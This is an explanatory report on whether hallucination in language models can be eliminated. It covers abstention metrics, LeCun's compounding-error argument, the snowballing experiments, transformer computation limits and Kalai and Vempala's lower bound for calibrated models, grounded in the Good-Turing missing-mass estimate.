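# Can hallucination in language models be eliminated, or is there a floor on factual error?

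## What hallucination is and what a floor on error would mean

Large language models are computer programs that generate text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. These models rarely make mistakes about facts that many texts repeat, such as Einstein's birthday. On less familiar matters, they sometimes produce false statements that sound as fluent and confident as true ones, which researchers call hallucinations. Since 2023, researchers have argued over whether better engineering could eliminate hallucinations or whether some share of error is unavoidable.

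### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability might fall on "Paris"; after "She ordered the tuna", it might spread over "sandwich", "salad" and many others. The program then picks one token, usually by sampling (a random draw in proportion to the probabilities), adds it to the text and repeats the computation. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole passage:

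p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given". Mathematically, then, a language model is a probability distribution over texts. The computer scientists Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that the same distribution can serve to predict text or to generate it, and that the two jobs have different standards of success. Their example is a sentence about one Alexa Wilkins, who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday at a particular restaurant. A phone keyboard that offers "sandwich" after "tuna" predicts well, because people do write such sentences. A chatbot that generates the whole sentence from nothing has almost certainly produced a falsehood.

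The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers to give higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. A model with only this training is called a base model. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) stresses that no label marks any sentence as true or false at this stage, so the model has only examples of fluent language to learn from. In post-training, developers then shape how the model answers, for example with human ratings or automatic rewards, and can make "I don't know" a more likely response. Many products also add retrieval, which means that the system looks up documents or databases while answering, instead of relying on what the model has stored.

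### What counts as a hallucination

From here on, "hallucination" means a plausible but false statement that a model presents as true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. Each date was plausible, and nothing in the wording marked it as a guess.

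The model could instead have abstained by declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Hedged answers, such as "I would guess some time in autumn", fall somewhere between answering and abstaining, but most scoring schemes count every response as right, wrong or abstained. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) deliberately adopt this simplification in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

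Many errors, such as misspellings, are not hallucinations. Mistakes in addition are harder to classify because they are false statements, but Kalai and Vempala observe that people often call them reasoning or arithmetic errors instead. Sums are systematic facts, which follow from a rule that a model could learn. Most of the theory concerns arbitrary facts, which follow from no rule and can only be known by having seen them. Birthdays are the standard example, and what a particular person ate for lunch is another.

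*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hallucinations from planning errors and "incentive errors". A program that operates a web page makes a planning error if it has the page right but chooses a poor action, and it hallucinates if it reports clicking a button that does not exist. In an incentive error, a model gives a confident answer despite internal signs of uncertainty, because training has rewarded confidence. Excluding incentive errors is awkward, because a bluffed birthday is a false statement presented as true. It also meets the paper's own formal definition, under which an output is a hallucination if it contains at least one claim that is false in the reference world. This report therefore counts bluffs as hallucinations, whatever produced them.

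Older research used the word "hallucination" differently, to mean a mismatch between an output and a document the model had been given to translate or summarise. Liu and colleagues illustrate the conflict between the two meanings with a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher may call this answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering may call it true.

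*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses "hallucination" only for outputs that conflict with the training data or the input, and treats truth about the world as a separate matter, "factuality". For example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 might name Tokyo as host of the latest Summer Olympics, although Paris has since hosted them. That answer is false, but it isn't a hallucination under this definition because it agrees with the training data. If a model is given a document that places the 2024 Games in Cape Town and is asked what the document says, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination because it conflicts with the document, even though Paris did host the Games.

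This disagreement does not much affect the question of a floor, because the bound that Kalai and colleagues proved in 2025 covers both definitions. Their proof assumes training data free of error, and a false output cannot agree with data that contains only truths. Contradicting a supplied document is a different problem. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must do this, since anyone who can check an output against the document can filter out the contradictions.

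### A hundred questions, several scores

SimpleQA is a test of short factual questions with one right answer each. OpenAI published results on it for two of its 2025 models, gpt-5-thinking-mini and the older o4-mini. Rescaled to 100 questions, they look like this (the last four rows are arithmetic on the first three):

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right (also the accuracy, in %) | 22 | 24 |
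| Wrong (also the error rate, in %) | 26 | 75 |
| Abstained | 52 | 1 |
| Coverage: share of questions answered | 48% | 99% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, as a share of everything not right | 33% | 99% |
| Right, as a share of answers given | 46% | 24% |

Accuracy is slightly higher for o4-mini than for gpt-5-thinking-mini, but o4-mini's error rate, the share of all questions answered wrongly, is almost three times as high. Abstentions count in the total but not as errors, so gpt-5-thinking-mini's error rate is 26% even though 54% of the answers it did give were wrong. The 54% is the figure that should matter to someone who has just received an answer.

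*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) expresses the error rate as coverage multiplied by the share of answers that are wrong. A developer can therefore lower the error rate by cutting coverage, without making any answer more reliable. Kalai and colleagues' 2026 run of SimpleQA shows something close to this. They report that GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. The error rate is lower than in OpenAI's table, but about 57% of the answers given are wrong. The two runs may have used different settings, so the comparison illustrates the arithmetic but isn't evidence of a trend.

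Models with the same accuracy can also hallucinate at different rates if one abstains more often. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests models' knowledge of entities drawn from a knowledge graph, found that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described the entity correctly in 38.80% of cases. Llama abstained more often, and its hallucination rate was 30.00%, compared with 58.67% for Gemma.

Papers define "hallucination rate" differently. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* defines it as the share of all questions answered wrongly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) defines it as wrong answers as a share of everything the model did not get right, including partly correct answers. The same responses from gpt-5-thinking-mini would have a hallucination rate of 26% under the first definition and 33% under the second. For o4-mini, the rates would be 75% and 99%.

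### Four things that "inevitable" can mean

A program that outputs "I don't know" to every question is a language model that never hallucinates. Its error rate is zero, but so is its coverage, and nobody would pay for it. Yet Jackson and colleagues, who add a point for each right answer and subtract one for each wrong answer, calculate that such a model would have come 4th among the 36 they tested. Kalai and colleagues describe a slightly more useful example, a question-and-answer database joined to a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and add 3 and 8, and it abstains on anything outside its range.

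No proof, then, can show that every possible model must state falsehoods. What a proof can establish is a floor: a positive error rate that no model meeting stated conditions can go below. Everything hangs on the conditions. When someone writes that hallucination is inevitable, the claim may be any of these:

1. For every model, there is some question that it gets wrong.
2. Every model errs at a positive rate on a stated mix of questions.
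3. Every model errs at a positive rate if it must also answer a given share of the questions.
4. Every model errs at a positive rate if it must reproduce the statistics of its training text.

Proving that for each model there is some question it gets wrong does not show how often it errs, since one bad question among billions would make the claim true. Kalai and Vempala similarly observe that language models commonly give every string of text, including false ones, some probability above zero, so they will hallucinate with positive probability. If that probability is tiny, hallucinations will be rare, so the rate is what needs a bound. A program that always abstains gets no question wrong unless the proof counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so readers should check how the proof treats abstention.

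A model's error rate can depend heavily on which questions it is asked. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, but none would reliably know the birthdays of strangers' pets. OpenAI holds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because there are real questions that nobody can answer. This puts a ceiling on accuracy, but not a floor on error. If 10 questions in 100 are unanswerable, accuracy cannot exceed 90%, but a model that abstains on those 10 can still have an error rate of zero. A mix of questions has a floor on error only if the conditions rule out abstention, most simply by requiring an answer every time.

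Requiring only a certain coverage is more realistic, but it can still produce errors. Suppose that a model has stored the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and can tell which 60 they are. If it must answer 60, it can avoid errors. If it must answer 80, it has to guess on 20. If those 20 questions are about birthdays, each guess has about one chance in 365 of being right, so nearly all 20 will be wrong. With k for the share of answers stored, c for the required coverage and g for the chance that a guess succeeds, the expected error rate, as a share of all questions, is at least (c − k)(1 − g) whenever c exceeds k. For yes-or-no questions g is one half, and the floor in the example falls from almost 20% to 10%. If the model can't tell stored answers from guesses, errors can appear well before coverage reaches 60%.

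The remaining claim, about reproducing the statistics of the training text, rests on a notion of calibration that differs from the usual one.

### Two kinds of calibration

Calibration is an idea from forecasting. The statistician A. P. Dawid explained it in 1982 with the example of a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A forecaster who gives the yearly average every day meets this standard but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy. For language models, confidence calibration means that about 80% of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence are right.

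Kalai and Vempala define a version of calibration for programs that generate text, called distributional calibration. A model is calibrated in this sense if it produces pieces of information about as often as they occur in the text it learned from. More exactly, for any probability z, the pieces of information that the model generates with probability close to z should, on average, appear in natural text with frequency z.

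The forecaster shows how much the two notions can differ. Suppose he must fill in a weather diary for a town where it rains on 30% of days, but the town's records have burned. If he writes "rain" on a random 30% of the pages and "dry" on the rest, the diary has exactly the right statistics, but about 42% of its entries are false (0.3 × 0.7 for the rainy days he calls dry, and the same for the dry days he calls rainy). Although people don't keep diaries this way, he could instead write "30% chance of rain" on every page, which would give him perfect confidence calibration and no false entries.

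A base model is in much the same position with arbitrary facts. Its training pushes it to produce birthdays the way natural text does, including birthdays of people it has no record of. The monofact rate can be used to estimate how many such facts are missing from its data. It is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. If 1,000 documents each state one birthday, and 200 of those birthdays appear in no other document, the monofact rate is 20%. Kalai and Vempala prove a lower bound on hallucination that depends on this rate and on the model's distributional calibration. They caution that this does not make hallucination inevitable, since post-training can reduce hallucination while making calibration worse.

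Confidence calibration carries no such penalty. It also fails as a measure of hallucination, as Kalai and colleagues show. A model that always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error if it is always wrong, and the largest possible calibration error if it is always right. Good confidence calibration gives a basis for abstaining, because a developer can set a threshold and withhold answers that fall below it. Papers often use "calibrated" for either kind of calibration, so evidence about one can be mistaken for evidence about the other. For example, a well-known chart shows GPT-4's calibration getting worse after post-training. Kalai and Vempala reprint the chart but note that it comes from a multiple-choice test and does not measure the generative calibration in their theorem.

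People who consider hallucination inevitable argue that a model must state some falsehoods if it answers a wide enough range of questions to be useful, or if it follows the statistics of its training text closely enough, no matter how much data and computing power its developers use. Others disagree, including OpenAI, which argues that models can abstain when uncertain. In their view, the proofs apply only to models that have to guess, and developers can build models that don't have to.

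## Does writing word by word under limited computation make errors inevitable? (2022 to 2025)

A language model writes one token after another and cannot delete any of them. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at New York University and Meta, argued in a 2024 Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*, that this makes long answers almost certain to go wrong. His argument concerns how the output is produced, so it would apply however much a model had learned. Other researchers have examined whether the limited computation a model can use for each token makes errors inevitable.

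### The compounding-error formula

LeCun pictures all possible texts as a tree that branches at every token, with the correct answers forming a smaller tree inside it. Suppose that each new token has a probability e of stepping outside the smaller tree, and that there is no way back in. The probability that an answer of n tokens is still correct at the end is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

which shrinks exponentially as n grows. If e is 0.001, or one slip per thousand tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

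The algebra is correct, as Miranda (2026) accepts in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*. The doubts concern the formula's assumptions that errors occur at a constant rate, that they are independent of one another and that the model never recovers from them. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025) in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* His slides for a 2025 seminar also include the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

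The risk of error varies from token to token. The next word after "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of" carries little risk, whereas in a sentence about an obscure person's birthday, nearly all the risk is in the day and the month. Even with uneven risk, a long answer can still be likely to contain an error. If a 1,000-token answer contains 20 facts, each with a 5% chance of error, and the other tokens carry no risk, the whole answer has a 36% chance of being correct, which is almost what the formula gives. But that chance depends on the number of facts rather than the number of tokens. Another 1,000 tokens of connecting prose would leave it at 36%, while another 20 facts would cut it to 13%.

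Whether the slips are independent matters more. Suppose a model averages one slip per thousand tokens, but all its slips fall in the one answer in ten where it has misread the question. Then 90% of its 1,000-token answers contain no error, and the rest contain ten slips each on average. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026), the loss of reliability in token-by-token writing also depends on how strongly the tokens are correlated.

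Whether a long answer is correct depends mostly on whether the model can repair its mistakes. Suppose it makes a mistake on one token in 1,000 and repairs 99% of these mistakes. Then only one token in 100,000 starts a lasting error, and a 1,000-token answer is correct 99% of the time. This falls to 90% at 10,000 tokens and 37% at 100,000 tokens, the same as for a 1,000-token answer without repair. Repair at this rate allows answers 100 times longer with the same reliability, but reliability stops falling with length only if the model repairs a growing share of its mistakes as its answers get longer.

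A model can write a wrong intermediate result, then correct it and give the right answer. LeCun's tree does not allow for this, because a wrong token stays in the text. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* pointed out that the probability of error can therefore rise and then fall as the text gets longer. A mistake that the model corrects in its working is not a hallucination, because the model does not end up presenting it as true. Miranda treats this as an empirical question and proposes testing whether (1 − e)ⁿ or a formula that allows for recovery better fits systems whose output a verifier checks along the way.

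The formula also explains little of the error on short factual questions, where hallucination is most common. With e at 0.001, a five-token answer would be right 99.5% of the time. For answers of that length to reach o4-mini's 75% error rate on SimpleQA, e would have to be about 0.25. Errors like these come from facts the model lacks, so shorter answers would not prevent them.

### Snowballing

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment on whether models do recover from errors. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, they asked ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set asked whether a number was prime. Another asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. The third listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a series of flights led from one city to another.

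Both models nearly always answered before explaining. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of GPT-4's answers and 98.40% of ChatGPT's. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime, then explained that 13 × 745 = 9,677, when the product is actually 9,685. The researchers then asked each model about each of its false claims in a new session. There, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. On average across the three sets, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims and ChatGPT 67%. Zhang and colleagues call it snowballing when a model makes a claim because it fits what the model has already written, even though the model would otherwise reject it.

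They also repeated the questions with the added instruction "Let's think step by step", which leads a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The error rates fell sharply:

| Questions | ChatGPT, direct | ChatGPT, step by step | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight connections | 82.0% | 27.8% | 88.4% | 4.2% |
| Prime numbers | 67.8% | 0.4% | 74.8% | 7.4% |
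| Senators | 30.6% | 0.0% | 87.0% | 0.0% |

Most of the remaining errors were snowballed ones. Of GPT-4's 58 wrong answers with step-by-step reasoning, 55 contained a claim that GPT-4 rejected when asked about it separately. In one answer, ChatGPT counted three flights out of a city when there were two, then invented a third to match. Choosing tokens more randomly hardly changed the results.

The high error rates in the direct condition do not measure general ability, because every number in the set was prime and a model inclined to answer "No" would fail almost every question. GPT-4's average accuracy of 16.6% is far below chance. The same inclination could explain some of the correct rejections of false factors, since "No" was the right answer when the researchers asked about them. It could not explain the flight results, where GPT-4 wrongly answered "Yes" to the original question and then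 rejected the individual flights it had invented.

Zhang and colleagues attribute snowballing to training. A model learns to continue text written by others, and then has to stay consistent with its own text, including any mistakes. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) gives a similar account, in which repeated wrong content strengthens associations learned in training. For example, a mention of *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely to follow, whether or not he is the right answer.

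Snowballing is evidence against independent errors, since one mistake makes the next more likely. It also counts against easy recovery, though GPT-4 did sometimes admit a mistake and revise its answer. Zhang and colleagues suggested encouraging this by training models on wrong solutions followed by an apology and the right answer. Reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, routinely produce long reasoning before they answer. Their developers train them to write it out and use it as further input, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes. The article also includes the objection that much of this text isn't useful and could be removed. A long trace therefore does not establish that a model has checked its work. Testing the compounding argument requires measuring the share of mistakes that the model catches before it answers.

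### Why the format alone adds no error

In response to arguments like LeCun's, Kalai and Vempala note that any probability distribution over whole texts can also be written as a series of next-token probabilities. For example, a model that produces entire sentences at once might produce "Ada was born in May" half the time and "Ben was born in June" the other half, both of which are true. A token-by-token version gives "Ada" and "Ben" a 50% probability each as the first word, then gives "May" a 100% probability after "Ada was born in". False sentences such as "Ada was born in June" have a probability of zero in both versions, so LeCun's e is zero at every token.

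The training objectives are identical too, because the logarithm of a document's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens. Kalai and Vempala conclude that, statistically, training on the next token does not cause hallucination. A positive e therefore needs some explanation other than the order in which the model produces words, though this does not show that e is small in real models.

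They note that their equivalence ignores how much computation is needed. They compare it to saying that a book can be produced one word at a time in a single pass, although writing a book usually takes many rounds of revision. They also acknowledge that, because their computation is limited, transformers, the type of model behind most current chatbots, may start a plausible sentence that has no truthful ending. For example, to give "Yes" the right probability as the first word of an answer about whether 9,677 is prime, a model must work out whether it is prime using only the computation available before that word.

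### How much one token's computation can achieve

A transformer passes the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. In every layer, components called attention heads combine information from different positions in the text by taking weighted averages. The amount of computation grows with the length of the text, but not with the difficulty of the question.

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) examines whether a single transformer layer can answer questions that require combining two facts. A prompt might list many people's mothers ("the mother of John is Helen") and then many professions ("Helen is a doctor"), and ask for the profession of John's mother. Mathematicians call this function composition, because you find the answer by applying one function (mother of) and then another (profession of).

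The proof involves three people. Grace knows everyone's mother, Faye knows every mother's profession, and Xavier has to answer the question about John. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace can tell him "Helen", but Faye doesn't know that Helen is the one who matters, so she must send enough for Xavier to look up any mother's profession. In the smallest case there are two mothers, Helen and Jane, and each is either a doctor or a teacher. That makes four possible lists, so Faye needs two bits to identify the right one. If she can send only one bit, she can tell Xavier Helen's profession but not Jane's, and he has to guess if John's mother is Jane.

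For n mothers and n professions, Faye needs n log₂ n bits. An attention layer can bring far less than that from Faye's part of the prompt to the place where the answer must appear. Each head delivers only a weighted sum, made of d numbers, plus one number for the total weight. With H heads and p bits per number, this comes to H(d + 1)p bits. If that is less than n log₂ n, and the list of professions is random, the layer's error rate is at least

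(n log₂ n − H(d + 1)p) ÷ (3n log₂ n)

A layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number can deliver 66,048 bits. A list of 4,096 professions needs 49,152 bits, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate. A list of 8,192 needs 106,496 bits, so the layer must fail on at least 12.7% of questions. This minimum approaches one third as the list grows, but never exceeds it.

The proof counts any response other than the correct profession as a failure. Peng and colleagues also describe a simple strategy in which Faye sends as many complete entries as she can and leaves out the rest. This strategy comes within about a factor of three of the bound. Xavier then knows which professions he is missing, so he could reply "I don't know" about those mothers and never say anything false.

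Real models have many layers, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Peng and colleagues suspect that deeper models have the same weakness. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the result by proving that models with L layers have difficulty with a longer chain of such lookups, whose length depends on L. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) proves a similar limit for one layer of a state-space model, an alternative to the transformer.

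Writing out the intermediate step removes much of the difficulty. A model asked which country Alan Turing was born in can first write that he was born in London and then look up London. For longer chains of lookups, Peng and colleagues prove that the number of written steps a single layer needs grows at least in proportion to the square root of n/(Hdp). But the constant in their proof is so small that, for the layer in the example above, the chain they use contains even one lookup only when the list has more than 655 million entries.

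Their result for models with any fixed number of layers concerns memory. A transformer can compute its next token with working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length. Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that this is too little memory for some problems, such as deciding whether permitted steps can lead from one state to another. The flight questions in Zhang and colleagues' experiment are of this type. But the limit applies only above some unknown problem size, so it cannot by itself explain why models failed with 14 cities.

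### Tasks that take too long

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) draw a stronger conclusion from computing time. Their theorem is that a model will "unavoidably hallucinate" if a prompt of N tokens contains a task whose computation grows at least as fast as n³, with n smaller than N. One of their examples is multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers) with n rows and columns each, which takes about n³ multiplications by the ordinary method. They estimate that a model's core operation takes about N² × d arithmetic operations, where d is the number of values that represent each token. They also measured a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and found that it performs 109,243,372,873 arithmetic operations on any 17-token prompt, whether the prompt is about renewable energy or an equation.

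The proof compares the computation needed for the whole task with the computation in one core operation, but a model repeats that core operation for every token it writes. The Llama figure is about 6.4 billion operations per token, so 1,000 tokens of working would add about 6.4 trillion. Even one core operation may provide enough computation for the task, since n³ is smaller than N² × d whenever n is smaller than both N and d. The 1965 theorem that Sikka and Sikka rely on shows that some problems need more time than others, but not how much time any particular problem needs.

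They also define "hallucination" more broadly than usual, to include right answers that a model reaches by accident, without carrying out the task correctly. This makes it easier to prove that hallucination is unavoidable, but makes the result less informative about false statements.

Sikka and Sikka don't believe that reasoning models escape the limit, though they offer this as intuition and leave a rigorous analysis to later work. They argue that each step still uses the same limited amount of computation, but this overlooks the number of steps. Their better argument is that many tasks would take more tokens than a model could realistically produce. They cite researchers at Apple, who found that reasoning models fail on large versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The shortest solution for 20 discs has 1,048,575 moves, so writing them all out would take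 millions of tokens. A model could still explain the method correctly and decline to list the moves.

The most important claim in *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka) for the question of a floor is that one model cannot, in general, check another's work on such tasks, because checking can be harder than doing. To confirm by brute force that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, a checker would have to compare about 10¹⁷ routes. The argument holds for claims that something is the best possible, but many other answers are much easier to check than to find. For example, anyone can add up the length of a proposed route or multiply two proposed factors.

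The main proof in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses diagonalization, a technique from computability theory, but the paper also lists tasks that particular classes of model are too slow to complete. According to the paper, every existing model runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Such a model cannot list all strings of length m made from two letters, because there are 2ᵐ of them. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, it also cannot solve every case of the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total.

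Xu and colleagues tested the string-listing task on five models released in 2023 and 2024. Each model had three attempts per task and passed if any attempt was complete. They tried lengths up to seven with two letters and up to five with three letters. The table gives the greatest length at which each model passed:

| Model | Two letters | Three letters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 3 | 3 |
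| GPT-3.5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | 5 |

GPT-4 Turbo passed at length five with the letters a, b and c, but failed the same task with x, y and z.

These results fit the prediction that every model fails eventually, but a lack of computing time is an unlikely cause. The two-letter list at length seven has 128 entries and 896 characters, which is short enough for any of these models to write, and each entry is easy to work out. The models seem to have lost their place, which is closer to the slips LeCun described than to a shortage of computation. The theoretical limit concerns lists too long for any person or language model to write out in a reasonable time. The prompt also told the models to answer directly, not with a script.

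### Ways around the limit

Longer reasoning gives a model more computation, since every extra token brings another pass through its layers. It can also lead the model to a method that needs less computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The obvious recursive method takes exponential time because it repeatedly recalculates the same values, whereas storing earlier values takes linear time. But each extra token is also another chance to make a mistake. A longer answer is more reliable only if the additional computation, including any checking, prevents more errors than the additional length introduces, as it clearly did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

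Running code avoids much of that trade-off. A model can write a few lines that test whether 9,677 is prime, and a processor will do the arithmetic without losing intermediate results. Xu and colleagues accept that their main theorem does not apply to models with such outside help. Tasks that take exponential time are still slow with code, and the program may be wrong, though software can check the results of some tasks, as proof checkers do in mathematics.

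Neither method gets rid of tasks that take too long, but a model can abstain from those. A program can run any correct algorithm, count its steps and output "I don't know" when it reaches its limit. It never gives a false answer, though it answers fewer questions as the tasks get harder. So a limit on computation rules out some correct answers, but it forces a false one only if the model cannot detect that it has failed or must answer anyway.

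In the subset-sum problem, for example, a model that finds numbers that add up to the target can check the sum and safely answer "yes". If it runs out of time, it can truthfully report that it found no such set. It hallucinates only if it answers "no" without finishing the search.

Real models often get no such warning. When GPT-4 answered "No" before doing any working, it had no unfinished calculation to detect. It gave wrong answers to 1,251 of Zhang and colleagues' 1,500 direct questions, but when asked afterwards to check the false claims in its explanations, it failed to reject them in only 165 cases. Withholding every answer whose explanation it rejected would have cut its error rate from 83.4% to 11.0%. The experiment did not measure how many correct answers GPT-4 would also have withheld, because the researchers used the check only on false explanations.

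## The lower bound for calibrated models (2023)

In November 2023, Kalai and Vempala posted a proof of a lower bound on how often a language model states falsehoods about facts that no amount of computing time would let it work out, such as a stranger's birthday. The bound applies to any architecture, even if the training data contains no errors. It is strongest for models with distributional calibration, whose output follows the statistics of their training text.

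### Estimating what the training data lacks

The proof builds on the old statistical problem of estimating how likely the next document is to contain a fact that none of the previous n documents contained. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass. Nobody can measure it directly, because it depends on unseen facts. In 1953, I. J. Good published an estimate that he and Alan Turing had developed while breaking German ciphers. The estimate is the number of facts that have appeared exactly once, divided by n. The monofact rate is this Good-Turing estimate applied to training data.

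Hsu (2025) explains in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* that the estimate amounts to leaving out one document at a time. Suppose that ten documents each state one birthday. Three give Ada's, two Ben's, two Cleo's, and one each Dan's, Eve's and Femi's. If you leave out one document, the other nine lack its fact only when it gives Dan's, Eve's or Femi's birthday, which is three cases in ten. An eleventh document relates to these ten almost as the left-out document does to the other nine, so there is roughly a 30% chance that it will state a birthday that the ten don't contain.

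Let p(y) be the probability that a document states fact y. The expected monofact rate is the sum of p(y)(1 − p(y))ⁿ⁻¹ over all facts, and the expected missing mass is the sum of p(y)(1 − p(y))ⁿ. On average, the monofact rate is never below the missing mass and exceeds it by at most 1/n. This holds however common or rare the facts are, as long as the documents are drawn independently from one unchanging source.

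A particular training set can still be unrepresentative. McAllester and Schapire proved a confidence interval for the missing mass in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* (2000). Kalai and Vempala use later versions of this result. With ten documents, the interval is too wide to be useful. With a million, the monofact rate is within 0.8 percentage points of the missing mass in at least 99% of cases.

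Collecting more text doesn't necessarily lower the monofact rate. Kalai and Vempala note that in many large datasets, a constant fraction of entries appear exactly once even as the dataset grows. Developers also remove duplicate documents before training, which can leave more facts appearing only once. But Kalai and Vempala do not measure the monofact rate of any real training set, so their theorem alone does not give a hallucination rate for any actual model.

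### Why a calibrated model must guess

Kalai and Vempala use "factoid" for any arbitrary, plausible claim, true or false. In their simplified world, each training document contains at most one factoid, and every factoid in the training data is true. The model receives no prompt and generates whole documents. Its hallucination rate is the share of those documents that contain a false factoid.

They also assume that false factoids vastly outnumber true ones and that, given the training data, every unseen factoid is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency in natural text. They call this second assumption regularity.

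Suppose the missing mass is 20%, so facts from the training data make up 80% of the factoids in new text. A model that only repeats training facts produces them 100% of the time, which is on average 25% more often than they appear in new text. To be calibrated, about 20% of the factoids it produces must be ones that were not in its training data. The model cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, so nearly all of them will be false.

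Regularity lets a calibrated model move only a tiny amount of probability from unseen factoids to training facts. It can move some because factoids that it generates with equal probability only have to match natural text on average, as a group, and a group can include both training facts and unseen factoids. With 10¹² unseen factoids, each has an expected frequency of at most 1 in 10¹², so grouping a million training facts with them would shift at most a millionth of the output on average.

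Choosing carefully among the unseen factoids doesn't help the model either. If at most a million of the 10¹² are true, each has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being true.

A calibrated model can also do much worse than this. If it generates every possible factoid with equal probability, they all fall into one group whose average probability is right, so the model is calibrated even though almost everything it states is false. A weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated in the same way.

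Real models are never perfectly calibrated, so the theorem subtracts a term for miscalibration. This term is the share of the model's output that would have to change for every group to match its average frequency in natural text. Kalai and Vempala expect it to be low for base models because simple adjustments can calibrate a predictor while also improving its score on measures like the one used in training.

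### The bound in numbers

Let δ be the chance that one is willing to accept of the bound failing. Kalai and Vempala prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − (3/δ) × (true facts ÷ false factoids) − √(6 ln(6/δ) ÷ n)

For a 99% guarantee, δ is 0.01, so 3/δ is 300 and the last term is about 6.2/√n. The paper's introduction rounds this up to 7/√n. Its explanation of the formula also mentions the constants 60 and 6, which fit a 95% guarantee.

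Suppose that a model learns from a million documents, 200,000 facts appear in exactly one of them, and there are a million true facts and 10¹² plausible falsehoods. The calculation is then:

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Monofact rate: 200,000 ÷ 1,000,000 | 0.2000 |
| Subtract for the ratio of facts to falsehoods: 300 × 10⁶ ÷ 10¹² | 0.0003 |
| Subtract for sampling error: 6.2 ÷ √1,000,000 | 0.0062 |
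| Lower bound before miscalibration | 0.1935 |

A perfectly calibrated model would therefore hallucinate in at least 19% of its documents. With miscalibration of 5%, the bound falls to about 14%. Once miscalibration reaches 19.35%, the bound is zero.

The model that only repeats training facts has miscalibration of about 20%, so the theorem allows it a hallucination rate of zero. The theorem also allows a rate of zero for a model that writes "I don't know" wherever a calibrated model would guess. Kalai and Vempala remark that such statements are unlikely when the training data doesn't contain them. In their theorem, a model is miscalibrated if abstentions are more common in its output than in its training text, even if its stated confidence is accurate.

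The ratio of facts to falsehoods matters more for some facts than for others. A birthday has only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so at 99% confidence the ratio term is 300 ÷ 364, or 0.82, well above a monofact rate of 0.2. At 90% confidence, the term drops to 0.08, and the average loss is at most about 0.5%. The constant of 300 is so large because it comes from Markov's inequality, a general but crude way of turning a statement about averages into a guarantee. The theorem is better suited to claims with many details, such as who ate what, when, where and why, because they have vastly more false combinations than true ones.

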